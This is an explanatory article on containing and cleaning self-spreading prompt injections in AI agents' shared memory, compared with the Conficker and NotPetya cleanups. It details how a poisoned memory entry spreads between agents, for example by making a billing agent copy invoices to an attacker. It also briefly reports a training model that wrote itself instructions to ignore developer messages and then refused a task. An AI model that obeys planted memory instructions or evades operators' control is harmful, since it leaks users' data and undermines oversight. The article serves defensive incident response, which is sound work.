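# Recovering infected AI agents: lessons from the Conficker and NotPetya cleanups

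## Computer worms, agents with shared memory, and the two outbreaks

A computer worm is a program that spreads from one machine to another without help from their users. Deleting it from one machine is only part of a cleanup, because a copy elsewhere on the network can reinfect machines that administrators have already cleaned. Groups of AI agents may face a similar problem. Some agents save notes to a memory that other agents read, and a malicious instruction in those notes can pass from agent to agent and return to one that its operator has just cleaned.

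The Hacker News' *AI "Mind Viruses" Can Spread Between Agents Through Persistent Prompt Files* (2026) reported no evidence that self-copying instructions of this kind had spread successfully outside experiments, so there is no known agent cleanup to learn from. The closest precedents are the cleanups after two Windows outbreaks, Conficker in 2008 and NotPetya in 2017.

### Worms and their hosts

IADC Lexicon's *Worm* reproduces a US government glossary entry that defines a worm as a "self-replicating, self-propagating, self-contained program" that spreads over a network. IEEE's *Worm* adds the usual distinction that a worm runs on its own, while a virus has to attach itself to an existing program or file.

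Malicious text in an agent's memory meets only part of that definition. It can replicate and spread, but it is not self-contained, because it does nothing until a language model reads it. Under a slightly wider definition that covers both cases, a worm is a program or text that makes its hosts copy it to other hosts without their operators intending it. A host can be a machine or an agent. A carrier is anything that takes the infection from one host to another, such as a shared folder, a USB drive or a memory entry.

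### How an agent remembers

An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, so it can read, write and act over many steps. An agent that handles a company's billing might open an email, look up the order, write the invoice, send it and file a note about the customer.

*AI Meets Brain* (2025), a survey of memory in agents, explains that a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, stay frozen after training. A malicious email can therefore change only the text that the model reads, not the model itself.

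The context is the text a model works from during one session, including whatever the software loaded from memory. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, the documentation for its hosted agents, each session starts with a fresh context by default, and anything the agent built up disappears when the session ends.

Developers get round this by keeping text outside the model. Private memory consists of notes, summaries and configuration files that only one agent reads. Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, loads two sorts of saved text at the start of every session: instruction files that people write, and notes that the model writes for itself from its users' corrections. (A team can also share the instruction files, in which case they are no longer private.)

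A shared memory store is a database or set of files that several agents write to and read from. In Anthropic's hosted service, the store appears to each agent as an ordinary folder, and a change made in one session reaches the other sessions that share the store. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* says several agents can work on one store at the same time, and lists Netflix and Rakuten among the companies using its agent memory.

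A large memory store will not fit into a model's context, so the software has to choose which entries to include. *SMSR* (2026), a paper on defending agent memory, describes a common method. The software turns the agent's request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, compares that list with the lists for the stored entries, and places the few closest entries before the request. Those entries then shape what the model does, much as worked examples would, and the paper sums this up by equating data in agent memory with instructions.

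Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark for attacks on agent memory, reduce the whole arrangement to two lines:

cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

Here xₜ is the request that opens session t, and Mₜ₋₁ is the memory left by the previous session. The retrieval method ρ selects the entries cₜ that go into the context. When the session ends, the update method U uses the session's record, τₜ, to produce the new memory Mₜ. Each session reads what earlier sessions wrote, which is enough for an infection to carry over from one session to the next.

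### One infection in four steps

Prompt injection is text in material an agent reads that the agent obeys as if its operator had written it. The harm usually ends with the session. But David Kasabji, a threat analyst interviewed in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026), points out that an instruction planted in memory can take effect weeks later, in a conversation the attacker has nothing to do with. The case below extends an example from Yang and colleagues to two agents.

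1. An agent reads a malicious text. It handles supplier mail, and one email contains a line stating that the company copies every outgoing invoice to a certain outside address. The attacker has broken into nothing, and has only put a sentence where an agent would read it.

2. The agent saves it. At the end of the session the memory software writes a summary to the shared store, and the summary includes the "rule" about invoices. The store now holds a poisoned entry, meaning a memory entry that carries a malicious instruction or a false fact planted to steer the agent. An earlier version of the documentation from Anthropic warned of exactly this: agents can write to an attached store by default, so an injection could put malicious content there, and later sessions would read it as trusted memory.

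3. Another agent retrieves it. Some days later a billing agent looks up how to send an invoice, and the poisoned entry is a close match. The two agents have never exchanged a message. Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MAPLE-Guard*, describe how such an entry can lie dormant, move from private into shared memory, and reach an agent that the attacker never targeted. A guard that only watches messages between agents would miss it.

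4. That agent acts on the entry and saves it again. It sends the invoice to the outside address as well as to the customer, and the record of its session goes into the store. There are now two entries, and the newer one reads like a precedent.

The text is a worm because agents re-save it in step 4. An entry that agents retrieve and obey but never write back can do harm for as long as it stays in the store, but it does not multiply. Yang and colleagues distinguish persistence, in which a later session retrieves the original poisoned entry, from propagation, in which the poison appears in new entries or in older harmless entries that the memory software has since rewritten. To avoid producing copies artificially, they left retrieved memories out of the record that each session saved. Poison still spread to further entries in all five memory systems they tested.

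None of the steps is certain. With unrefined attack texts, four of the five systems stored at least part of the text in about 98% of runs, but when a later session retrieved it, their agents carried out the attacker's aim only about a quarter of the time. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) bred self-copying ideas and released them among agents. In *Mind Viruses*, they judge the present risk to be real but limited.

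### Why a restart does not help

Restarting an infected agent ends its session and discards the context, including any malicious instruction that wasn't saved elsewhere. But the next session builds a new context from the same private memory and shared store. If the poisoned entry is still there and still matches the agent's work, the software will give it to the model again. Switching to a different model doesn't remove the entry either, although the new model may be less likely to follow it.

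*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026) describes the underlying pattern as a sequence. Malicious text goes into a saved file or state, a model later reads it, and the agent then takes a risky action. Any amount of time can pass between the writing and the reading, so the sequence can continue after a restart.

A reservoir, a term borrowed from epidemiology, is a place where the infection survives while hosts are cleaned, and from which it returns. Reinfection is the infection of a host that had been successfully cleaned. In a fleet of agents, the shared store is the obvious reservoir, but private memory can be one too. If an operator empties the shared store but overlooks one agent's own notes, that agent may write the infectious instruction back the next morning.

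### Conficker and NotPetya

Conficker first appeared in November 2008. It entered through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched on 23 October, but many owners had not installed the patch. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, cite a figure of one machine in three still without it in January 2009. A new version released on 29 December 2008 could also spread through USB drives and shared folders. *Conficker and beyond* cites reports of 7 to 15 million infected machines. Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran (2009), in *An Analysis of Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points*, thought the press figures were probably too high. They counted 4.7 million internet addresses for the first version and 6.7 million for the second, but because one machine can appear under many addresses, they put the number of actively infected machines at under 1 million and under 3 million. In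 2009 an industry coalition, the Conficker Working Group, largely cut the worm off from its makers by registering or blocking the web domains where infected machines checked for instructions, but the machines stayed infected. The group's *Lessons Learned* (2010) calls the failure to clean them its biggest, and nearly a million were still infected six years after the outbreak, long after the attackers had given up on them.

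NotPetya hit Ukrainian banks, ministries and electricity firms on 27 June 2017 and spread the same day to companies in other countries, including the Danish shipping group Maersk. It posed as ransomware, which locks a victim's files and sells back the key. Bekker's *Inside a Domain Controller Nightmare* recounts that it actually encrypted the part of the disk that a computer needs to start, leaving the machine unrecoverable. The attack halted Maersk's operations worldwide and cost the company $250 million to $300 million or more. The worst loss was among its domain controllers, the servers that hold a Windows network's directory of users, machines and access rights, which Microsoft calls Active Directory. Maersk had about 150 of them and no separate backup, because each synchronized its data with the others and could in theory replace any of them. NotPetya wiped all of them except one in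 Ghana that a power cut had taken offline.

Maersk had many replicas of its directory, but it needed a snapshot to recover from that loss. A replica is a live copy that software keeps matched to the original, so it also receives any damage to the original. A snapshot is a dated copy that later changes do not alter.

Conficker was hard to clean up partly because it was hard to notice. An infected machine kept working while the worm disabled Windows updates and common antivirus products, so its owner had little reason to look for trouble. The worm could also return to a cleaned machine from a neighbouring one. NotPetya was destructive and obvious within minutes, but Maersk had trouble finding anything intact to rebuild its network from.

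An infection among agents could easily combine the problems of both outbreaks. It would probably be as hard to notice as Conficker, since the billing agent in the example still sends correct invoices to the right customers. Similarly, when Yang and colleagues poisoned memories that already held a long history, the agents did their ordinary tasks almost as well as before. Once the operator notices the infection, they may have the same problem as Maersk and need to find out whether a clean copy of the memory exists.

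### The comparison as a hypothesis

The case for learning from the two cleanups rests on four likenesses.

| In a Windows network | In a fleet of agents | The supposed likeness |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | Agent | The host that catches the infection and passes it on |
| Shared folder | Shared memory store | A place where many hosts write and many read |
| Removable drive | Files passed between agents | A carrier that bypasses the main channel |
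| Domain controller | The store or configuration that all agents trust | What every host relies on, and what a rebuild must start from |

This is a hypothesis, and there are reasons to doubt it. A Windows machine that runs a worm's code does what the code specifies, but a model may follow a malicious entry one day and not the next. The model may also reword the instruction when it saves it again, which makes the copies harder to search for.

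The shared store also appears in two rows of the table. In a fleet of agents, one store may both carry the infection and be what all the agents trust, so cutting it off to stop the spread also removes what they need to work. A Windows administrator, by contrast, can close a shared folder and leave the domain controller running, because the two are separate.

### An example fleet

A hypothetical fleet of 40 agents illustrates the later steps of a recovery. Each agent completes 50 tasks a day, or 2,000 in total across the fleet. The agents share one memory store, which gains 500 entries a day, or one for every four tasks. The operator takes a snapshot of the store every night. These numbers are modest by commercial standards. A single store in Anthropic's service holds up to 10,000 memories, and this fleet would fill one in 20 days if nobody pruned it.

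Suppose a poisoned entry enters the agents' memory on a Monday at noon and the operator discovers it on Thursday at noon. In those three days the agents have completed 6,000 tasks, any of which might have retrieved the entry, and added 1,500 more entries, any of which might contain a copy. The operator could impose a write freeze, a temporary block on all changes to shared and private memory during a cleanup. This would stop new copies from entering memory, but it would also block the 500 entries the agents would otherwise add each day. Sunday night's snapshot predates the poisoned entry but lacks everything useful the agents have saved since.

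## Stopping the spread before cleaning

The operator of the example fleet finds the poisoned entry at noon on Thursday. The Conficker cleanup suggests that the operator should stop the entry from spreading before deleting it. Microsoft advised administrators to deal with the worm in that order because infected machines could reinfect cleaned ones.

### Microsoft's order of steps

Microsoft's *Virus alert about the Win32/Conficker worm* gives business networks instructions that rely on a Group Policy, a set of Windows settings that an administrator writes once and the domain controllers pass on to every machine. The policy makes it harder for the worm to spread to another machine or reinfect the same one, but it doesn't remove the worm.

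1. Record the current settings. The next steps change permissions that Windows depends on, and the administrator will have to put them back later.

2. Block writes to the list of background services. Conficker installed itself as a Windows service with a random name. If nothing can write to the part of the registry (Windows's settings database) that lists these services, the worm can't add itself.

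3. Block writes to the Tasks folder, which holds jobs that Windows runs on a timetable. When the worm got into a machine with a stolen or guessed password, it left a job there that tried to reinfect the machine at regular intervals, as Batchelder, Bawany and colleagues (2012), in *Microsoft Security Intelligence Report, Volume 12*, explain. Removing the worm but not the job would achieve little.

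4. Turn off AutoPlay, the Windows feature that can start a program from a USB drive when someone plugs it in.

5. Wait for the policy to reach every machine. It generally takes 5 minutes to get to the domain controllers and another 90 to get to the rest. Microsoft suggests allowing "a couple hours", and more on some networks.

6. Clean the machines, with full antivirus scans on all of them. Microsoft also supplied a separate scanner, but that tool doesn't run continuously and so can't prevent reinfection.

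7. Restore the permissions. Deleting the policy may leave its restrictions in force, so the administrator has to set the original values again.

The wait in step 5 is needed because a machine cleaned in the first half hour might not have received the policy yet and could be reinfected. The wait is easy to skip, since the policy already exists and machines are still infected. Batchelder and colleagues describe a common case of reinfection, in which antivirus software on a server disinfects a shared folder and an infected computer with write access then connects and infects it again.

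The policy removed write access even from the Administrators group and Windows's own System account, presumably because the worm could act with their rights. Legitimate installers use the same rights, and Microsoft warned that applications, service packs and updates might fail to install while the policy was in force. This was a problem because infected networks needed an update to patch the flaw that Conficker exploited.

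### How cleaners spread the worm

Conficker impersonated whoever was logged on to an infected machine and used that person's credentials to reach other machines. The people most likely to log on to an infected machine were administrators who had come to clean it. Dark Reading (2012) describes how the worm uses an administrator's account to infect the rest of the network after the administrator logs on to troubleshoot.

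Microsoft therefore advised people cleaning a machine by hand to use a local account, which exists only on that machine, and above all to avoid a domain administrator's account. The next step was to stop the Server service. This closed the administrative shares, the built-in network folders through which the worm could spread, but it also affected other network resources that people needed. Microsoft advised disabling the service only during the cleanup.

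The administrator's tools could also spread the worm. Conficker often blocked access to security websites, so the administrator might have to download the patch on a clean computer and bring it over. Microsoft recommended burning the patch to a CD, because the worm can't write to a finished CD. The fallback was a USB drive, set to read-only if it had a switch for that. After using the drive, the administrator was supposed to check it for an autorun file that the worm might have added.

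### The same order for agents

For a fleet of agents, the equivalent order is to freeze writes to every store, stop scheduled jobs, end all running sessions, and only then clean.

The freeze on writes has to come first because, as in the model that Yang and colleagues use, agents save when a session ends. An operator who starts by shutting down sessions could therefore trigger the writes that the cleanup is meant to prevent. The freeze must also discard blocked writes, because software that queues them will deliver them when the freeze ends, after the cleaning.

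The operator stops scheduled jobs next because each one can open a new session and load the poisoned entry while old ones are still being closed. Ending the sessions then removes the copies of the text that exist only in their contexts. The timeline below compares this order with deleting the entry first.

| Time | Delete first | Freeze first |
|---|---|---|
| 11:50 | A billing session opens and loads the poisoned entry. | A billing session opens and loads the poisoned entry. |
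| 12:00 | The operator discovers the infection. | The operator discovers the infection. |
| 12:05 | The operator deletes the entry and all its copies. The store is clean. | The operator blocks all writes to memory and stops scheduled jobs. |
| 12:15 | The billing session ends, and the software saves a summary that includes the invoice "rule". The store is infected again. | The operator ends every session. The software tries to save their summaries, and the freeze blocks them. |
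| 12:30 | A new session looks up how to send an invoice and loads the new entry. | The operator deletes the entry and all its copies. No running session still holds the text. |

In the notation of the previous section, deleting the entry changes the store M but not cₜ, which the billing session has already loaded. The poison can then pass through the session's record τₜ into a store that the operator believes is clean.

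If the 40 agents work around the clock, each task takes about 29 minutes. About 40 sessions are in progress when the deletion happens, and since one task in four produces an entry, about ten of them will write to the store within the next half hour. Perhaps none of those ten has loaded the poisoned text, but a single session that has is enough to put it back in the store. A long coding session could hold the text for much longer than half an hour.

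Ending the sessions without cleaning the store fails for the same reason a restart does. Correcting the agent in conversation doesn't work either. *From Storage to Steering* (2026) describes a relapse in which a user tells the agent to stop following a malicious preference, but the agent returns to it in later tasks because the preference is still in memory.

The wait is probably shorter than it was for Conficker. *Agent Incident Response* (2026), a post from the security vendor Kovrr, lists similar containment steps and says they take minutes. That is plausible for a shared store with one permission setting. If private memory sits in files on many machines, the operator would be wise to try a harmless write to each store and confirm that it fails.

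### What current guidance recommends

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) contains the closest published match to this order. It considers a fleet whose agents all carry the same hidden destructive instruction. It proposes first revoking the agents' credentials, blocking outbound connections, turning off synchronization and automatic forwarding, making shared storage read-only, and isolating affected machines. Investigators would then preserve the evidence before rebuilding begins. The paper argues for this order because the first steps work even when nobody yet knows where the instruction is. However, the paper only analyzes the problem, and nobody has tried the procedure on an infected fleet.

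Its first two measures cover a case that the write freeze does not. A freeze stops new copies, but a billing agent that has already loaded the false rule can keep sending invoices to the attacker until its session ends. Revoking the agent's email credentials stops that immediately.

The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the industry coalition CoSAI, takes a narrower approach. Its procedure for injected memories suspends access to the poisoned part of memory, isolates the current session, analyses the content, and then deletes or relabels the bad records. It does not include a general freeze on writes. This may be enough if agents only read the poisoned entry. If agents copy it, other sessions may already contain it, and isolating one session does not stop the others from writing it back.

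CoSAI also advises making forensic copies before containment, whereas *Compositional Threat Analysis* puts containment first. The two conflict only partly, because a write freeze doesn't alter what is in the store, and the operator can copy the store after freezing it. Ending a session destroys its context, so the operator has to copy the context before the shutdown. NHIMG, an industry group, likewise recommends pausing writes and preserving the current context for investigators. The copies can still infect agents that read them, so the operator needs to keep them somewhere that no agent reads.

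Official guidance is less specific. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by six agencies in five countries, recommends that operators develop and test procedures to detect, contain and recover from a compromised agent, but it lists this as one of several good practices and doesn't give a sequence of steps.

### A cleaner that reads the poison

Someone or something has to read the store to find every copy of a poisoned entry, and an operator with thousands of entries will be tempted to give that job to an agent. The agent would then be in much the same position as a domain administrator logged on to a machine infected with Conficker, because it would have the poisoned text in its context and permission to change every store in the fleet.

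No published experiment seems to have tested whether a model can be infected by the memory it is cleaning, but the indirect evidence is not encouraging. *MemSecBench* (2026), a benchmark that follows poisoned memories from writing to repair, found that every combination of agent software and model it tested was susceptible to memory attacks. CoSAI warns that attackers can target AI tools used for forensic analysis, and suggests running those tools in isolated environments.

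An operator could tell the cleaning model to ignore any instructions in the entries it reads, but this may not work reliably. *Hidden in Memory* (2026), which planted false memories in assistants including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, found that such defences worked inconsistently across models and against attackers who adapted to them. The operator also cannot leave the cleaning to the memory system's routine processing. *Zombie Agents* (2026) found that shortening, summarizing and ranking memories did not reliably remove malicious instructions.

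Plain code is the safest way to read the entries, because it doesn't interpret them. A script can find every entry that contains the attacker's address, or set aside all 1,500 entries saved since Monday noon. But a search for the address will miss the rule if an agent has saved it as "copy invoices to the usual archive".

Searching for suspicious phrases has a similar problem. *AI Agent Memory Poisoning*, a December 2026 article by the consultancy Convective, recounts a case that OpenAI reported from training an unreleased model. The model occasionally wrote instructions to itself in the summaries that replace a full context. In one summary it told itself to ignore all developer messages, and in another it gave itself a persona without restrictions, but it disregarded both in the next context. It followed a third instruction, which limited the answer to 30 words and ruled out tools, and gave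 a short refusal to a medical research task. A filter for typical attack phrases would probably have caught the first two instructions but missed the harmful third.

A model can recognize a reworded rule, but it should have no tools, credentials or write access. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* recommends separating reading from acting in this way for any agent that reads untrusted content, and *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* similarly advises giving the two jobs to different agents. For a cleanup, the model could read one entry per session and return only "keep", "remove" or "unsure". Ordinary code would then carry out the verdict. A poisoned entry could still cause the model to return "keep", but it couldn't spread or affect the verdict on any other entry. The model should not write a report that other agents will read, because any poisoned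 text it quotes could infect them.

It may even be possible to detect injections without using the model's answer. *Hidden in Memory* also trained probes, small classifiers that run on a model's internal activity while it reads. The best probes scored between 0.93 and 0.99 at telling injected examples from clean ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Probes need access to the model's internals, which customers of a closed model generally don't have, and a high score on one set of attacks doesn't guarantee the same result on a new one.

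Human reviewers are technically immune to prompt injection, but a plausible false rule can still fool them. A reviewer may not know whether the company copies its invoices to an outside address, but can ask the accounts department. At half a minute each, the 1,500 entries from the example would take 12.5 hours to review. In one of CoSAI's procedures for poisoned memory, people inspect suspicious records after software has isolated them. A similar division of labour makes sense here. Code narrows the store by date, a restricted model sorts what remains, and people read the entries the model flags, along with any that tell agents how to behave. Reviewers should open these entries in a plain text viewer, since pasting one into an assistant with access to company systems would expose that assistant to the same attack.

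### What a freeze costs

There seem to be no published measurements of how much a write freeze disrupts a working fleet, but the example gives a rough idea. If the operator stops all 40 agents for four hours, the company loses about 330 tasks, the 80 or so entries those tasks would have produced, and any half-finished work in open sessions.

The operator can reduce this by restarting the agents without any shared or private memory. They would work more slowly and make mistakes that their notes would have prevented, but most tasks could continue. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* recommends designing for this kind of partial operation. Tasks that use memory to keep track of what has happened are dangerous to run this way, because an agent that can't record that it has sent an invoice may send it again. The operator should hold back such tasks unless the record also exists somewhere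 else, such as the billing database.

The Conficker freeze disrupted less normal work than a freeze on AI agents would. Analysts knew exactly where the worm installed itself, so Microsoft could block those two locations and leave users free to write documents and save files. In an agents' store, a poisoned entry can sit anywhere and look like any other entry. The agents' useful notes go through the same channel, so the operator has to block all new entries, including the useful notes.

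A long freeze may also weaken containment. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* warns that people disable, bypass, or grant broad exceptions to controls that block most legitimate work. During a cleanup, one agent with an exception can write poisoned content back and reinfect all the others.

This makes a partial freeze attractive, and Microsoft's policy is a precedent, since it could cover a whole domain or only one site or department. *AI Incident Response*, from Zenity, another security vendor, says that controls on a single session are often enough, but that persistent memory, shared credentials or queued actions call for wider containment. An infection that spreads through a shared store therefore needs wider containment. Freezing only part of the fleet is defensible if the remaining agents use a separate store, exchange no files with the infected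 group, and have logs showing that none of them retrieved the poisoned entry or anything derived from it.

Freezing only the agent that first saved the poisoned entry isn't enough. Securight's *Incident Response for Agents*, an online guide with no named author, proposes marking as untrusted everything a compromised agent wrote, so that other agents don't read it. In the example, this would mark the supplier-mail agent's entry but miss the second copy, which the billing agent saved under its own name.

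In a fleet with one shared store, dividing the freeze by type of entry is safer. The operator could block all free text but let plain code record invoice numbers, dates and amounts in fixed fields that have no room for an instruction. Agents could also save their notes to a holding area that no agent can read. The notes would survive the freeze but would need the same checks as the rest of the store before anyone loaded them into memory.

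## How Conficker came back to cleaned machines

Conficker could return to a cleaned machine in four ways. Three started from other machines or from drives, and the fourth was a job that the worm had left on the machine itself. If an administrator removed the worm but closed only one route, the machine looked healthy but was still open to the other three.

### The four routes

Conficker first spread through a flaw in the Windows service that shares files and printers, which Microsoft fixed in October 2008 with a patch called MS08-067. *A Foray into Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points*, by Porras, Saïdi and Yegneswaran, describes the attack based on an analysis of the worm's code. An infected machine picks internet addresses at random and tries to open a file-sharing connection to each. When a machine answers, the worm sends a specially built request containing a small program. The flaw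 makes the victim run that program, which connects back to the attacking machine, downloads the full worm and starts it as a Windows service. The attack works without a password or a click from the victim's owner. If an administrator cleans the machine but doesn't install the patch, the next infected machine that scans it can reinfect it.

The first version of Conficker could spread only this way, so the patch was enough to stop it. The second version could also log in to other machines, either with a logged-on user's credentials or by trying more than 240 common passwords, including "admin123" and "12345". It then copied itself to one of the machine's built-in network shares and ran the copy. The patch didn't prevent this, because Windows treated the worm as a user with a valid password.

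The third route was through removable drives, which needed no network. AutoRun is a Windows feature that reads a file called autorun.inf on a newly connected drive and can start the program named in it. Conficker wrote such a file to the removable drives it found. It also labeled its program "Open folder to view files" in the menu that Windows displays for a new drive, so a user trying to see their documents could start the worm by choosing the wrong entry. A USB stick that sat in a drawer during the cleanup could bring the infection back weeks later. US-CERT's *Microsoft Windows Does Not Disable AutoRun Properly* warned that two of the registry settings for turning the feature off didn't fully work, so some administrators had left this route open without knowing it.

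The last route was a scheduled job that the worm left after using a password to get into a machine. If the cleaner missed the job, the job kept trying to reinfect the machine.

| Measure | What it closed | How the worm could still return |
|---|---|---|
| Install the patch | The MS08-067 flaw | Passwords, drives, a leftover job |
| Choose strong passwords | Password guessing | The flaw, drives, a leftover job, the credentials of someone already logged on |
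| Turn AutoRun off | Automatic starts from drives | The flaw, passwords, a leftover job |
| Delete the scheduled job | The timer on that machine | Every route from other machines and drives |

One outbreak could use several of these routes. Conficker reached the Waikato District Health Board in New Zealand in December 2009, almost certainly on a USB stick that someone plugged into a parking company's workstation. According to Computerworld's *Anatomy of a Conficker infection*, the workstation was connected to the board's network but had no antivirus software and was missing some patches. In its report, the board also blamed weak passwords and heavy use of USB sticks. The board shut down 3,000 PCs, and RNZ's *Software could not eliminate virus* (2010) reported that five hospitals and 5,800 employees had no computer access for two days.

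### An outbreak on patched machines

The MS08-067 patch, the best-known defence against Conficker, did little for one university campus in 2009. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which publishes attack reports from network staff, carried the campus's account. *Some conficker lessons learned* (de Beaupré, 2009) reports that the vast majority of the infected machines had the patch, were centrally managed and ran up-to-date antivirus software.

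The campus's first recommendation was to stop an ordinary user's login from opening the administrative shares on other people's workstations, which suggests that the worm spread through those shares. If Alice can open the disk of Bob's computer without typing a password, a worm running under Alice's account can do the same. The staff also saw Conficker target individual domain administrators' accounts and try to guess their passwords.

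The campus also had not found a removal tool that caught everything the worm left behind, and de Beaupré judged that reinstalling an infected system was the only way to make it trustworthy again. Removal was hard partly because the worm used Windows's own access permissions to hinder or prevent it, according to Hypponen (2009) in *The Conficker Mystery*.

The campus account doesn't give the number of infected machines or the full details of the outbreak. It is good evidence that a patch and antivirus software were not enough, but weaker evidence that only reinstallation worked, since the post presents reinstallation as the usual advice and doesn't compare reinstalled machines with cleaned ones. Reinstallation does remove what the worm left behind, including the scheduled job. But the new system goes back on the same network, and if it gets its old administrator password and sharing permissions,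 the worm can return the same way.

### Rebuilt and reinfected

Ealing Council in west London had a second Conficker outbreak after rebuilding its infected machines. On 14 May 2009 someone in the housing department plugged in an infected memory stick, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Council left with £500 000 bill from virus infected memory stick*. The worm spread across the network and forced a shutdown. The council scanned all of its roughly 1,800 office PCs and rebuilt every infected one. Four days later the worm reappeared on a single PC and forced another emergency shutdown, as ITPro's *£1 million cost for council after Conficker infection* reports.

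One PC is less than 0.1% of the council's machines. *Council catches a cold* (Taylor, 2009), a post on a local blog, reproduces a council notice that dates a shutdown of the council's IT systems, including the website and telephones, to 20 May. That was probably the second shutdown, given the four-day gap. ITPro doesn't explain how the worm got back to that PC. The scan may have missed it, or someone may have plugged in another infected stick.

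The incident cost the council about £501,000, according to *Virus causes £500,000 IT damage*, a news report archived by News Sniffer. That included £90,000 lost when the council had to write off 1,838 parking tickets, and £25,000 in library fines it couldn't issue. ITPro's figure is around £1 million because it includes improvements the council planned afterwards, such as a £500,000 upgrade to Windows XP. Controls on USB ports and monitoring for unusual network activity would cost another £50,000 to £100,000. Neither report separates the cost of the reinfection from that of the first outbreak.

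### Machines that nobody cleaned

Rodney Joffe of the network company NeuStar says in *Conficker worm invades U.K. hospital IT network*, published by the radiology news site AuntMinnie, that several hospitals had removed Conficker from most of their computers but couldn't eliminate it. He says some hospital IT managers suspected medical devices, which the manufacturers controlled and the hospitals' own staff couldn't clean. Joffe thought they were probably right. Outside specialists could usually detect the worm's regular outgoing signal but not which device was sending it, which could have been an infusion pump, a scanner or a visitors' computer in a lounge.

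Backup systems were another reservoir, and Microsoft had better evidence for this one. Batchelder and colleagues write that administrators often traced an outbreak to a computer in the organization's own backup infrastructure. Many organizations had relaxed security on these systems to make them faster. The systems kept copying backup files, which were usually encrypted, back to clean servers, so they could spread the worm during normal operation.

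The same report describes a way to find such a source, whereas a scan of the victim finds only the latest copy of the worm. The administrator creates a decoy shared folder, fills it with program files, turns on logging and then lets everyone write to it. Ordinary users have no reason to change those files, so a machine that does is probably infected. Windows also keeps a log of the USB devices connected to a machine, which can help identify the stick that brought the worm in.

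### What Microsoft counted in 2012

In April 2012, when Conficker was still spreading, Microsoft attributed 92% of Conficker infections in organizations to weak or stolen passwords and 8% to flaws that already had a patch (Microsoft press release, 2012). Dark Reading and others repeated those numbers as shares of infections.

The business figures in the underlying analysis instead count infection attempts blocked by Forefront Endpoint Protection, Microsoft's antivirus product for companies. The table gives the split in percent, with equivalent figures for home computers. A dash means Batchelder and colleagues list no attempts of that kind.

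| Windows version | Business: passwords | Business: flaw | Home: passwords | Home: flaw | Home: AutoRun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2003 | 91 | 9 | 77 | 22 | 1 |
| Windows XP | 88 | 12 | 46 | 51 | 3 |
| Windows Vista | 100 | – | 77 | – | 23 |
| Windows 7 | 100 | – | 85 | – | 15 |

The business table lists no AutoRun attempts for any version, which is why 92% and 8% add up to 100%. In a wider sample of three weeks of reports, AutoRun made up 6% of incidents, passwords 60%, the flaw 20%, and infections that predated the antivirus software 15%. Microsoft collected all these data after it changed AutoRun in February 2011, so they can't show how much Conficker spread through AutoRun before the change.

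The three kinds of attempt are also not quite comparable. Microsoft recognized a password attack by the scheduled job that the worm creates after logging in, and an attack on the flaw by a step that comes after the worm has exploited it. In both cases the worm had already got past the first barrier when the antivirus software stopped it. But for AutoRun, the software counted every malicious autorun file it found, even on Windows 7, where the file couldn't have started the worm.

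For these reasons the 92% doesn't measure how machines became infected. The business figures leave out machines without antivirus software, where the worm was most likely to succeed. Some of the 100% scores also reflect the fact that Windows 7 never had the flaw. The password category combines password guessing with the worm's use of a logged-on user's credentials. Longer passwords would stop the guessing, but not a worm that is already acting as an administrator.

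The figures fit what happened on the campus. Where most machines had the patch, the worm spread mainly through passwords. On home computers with Windows XP, the flaw still accounted for about half of the blocked attempts. The worm's main route in each group seems to have depended on which weaknesses the owners had not fixed.

### Turning off AutoRun everywhere

Microsoft came close to testing the effect of blocking one carrier on nearly every machine at once. In Windows 7 it stopped AutoRun from starting programs on USB drives, and in November 2009 it offered the same change for older versions as an optional download. In February 2011 it began delivering the change through Windows Update. Faulhaber, Lambert and colleagues (2011) report in *Microsoft Security Intelligence Report, Volume 11* that more than 500 million computers installed it.

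By May 2011, Microsoft's removal tool was finding 59% fewer infections per scanned computer on Windows XP than in 2010, and 74% fewer on Vista, according to the company's *Autorun-Related Malware Declines and the June 2011 Security Bulletin Release* (2011). These figures cover all malware families that could spread through AutoRun, including Conficker.

Windows 7, which already had the new setting, and XP Service Pack 2, which Microsoft no longer supported, served as a rough comparison group. Threatpost's *AutoRun Infections Plummet Following Upgrade* reported little change in infections on either. If these worms had been declining for some unrelated reason, their numbers should have fallen on those machines too.

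The change also seems to have helped computers that were already protected, because their antivirus software blocked fewer attempts after the update. In Computerworld's *Windows XP, Vista AutoRun update reduces malware infections by 82%* (2011), Holly Stewart of Microsoft compared this effect to second-hand smoke. Jerry Bryant, also of Microsoft, gave the likely reason, that fewer infected systems were spreading malware. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the comparison group, since fewer infected drives should have helped the old XP machines as well. Perhaps those machines mostly exchanged drives with one another.

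AutoRun infections peaked at about 1.8 million in June 2010, eight months before the automatic update, and had fallen to just over 400,000 by May 2011, according to The Register's *Malware abusing Windows Autorun plummets* (2011). Some of that fall may have come before the update. During the same period, Microsoft was also adding new worm families to its removal tool, and owners were moving to newer versions of Windows.

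Microsoft couldn't count AutoRun infections directly either. Shostack (2011) explains in *Deeper insight into the Security Advisory 967940 update* that the company knew which malware could use AutoRun, but not which machines had caught it that way. To estimate each route's share, Faulhaber and colleagues divided each family's infections equally among the methods it was known to use. For Conficker, they assigned a quarter of infections each to the flaw, passwords, USB drives and AutoRun on network drives. The fall in infections doesn't depend on that guess, but it includes all infections by worms that could use AutoRun, even those that spread by another route.

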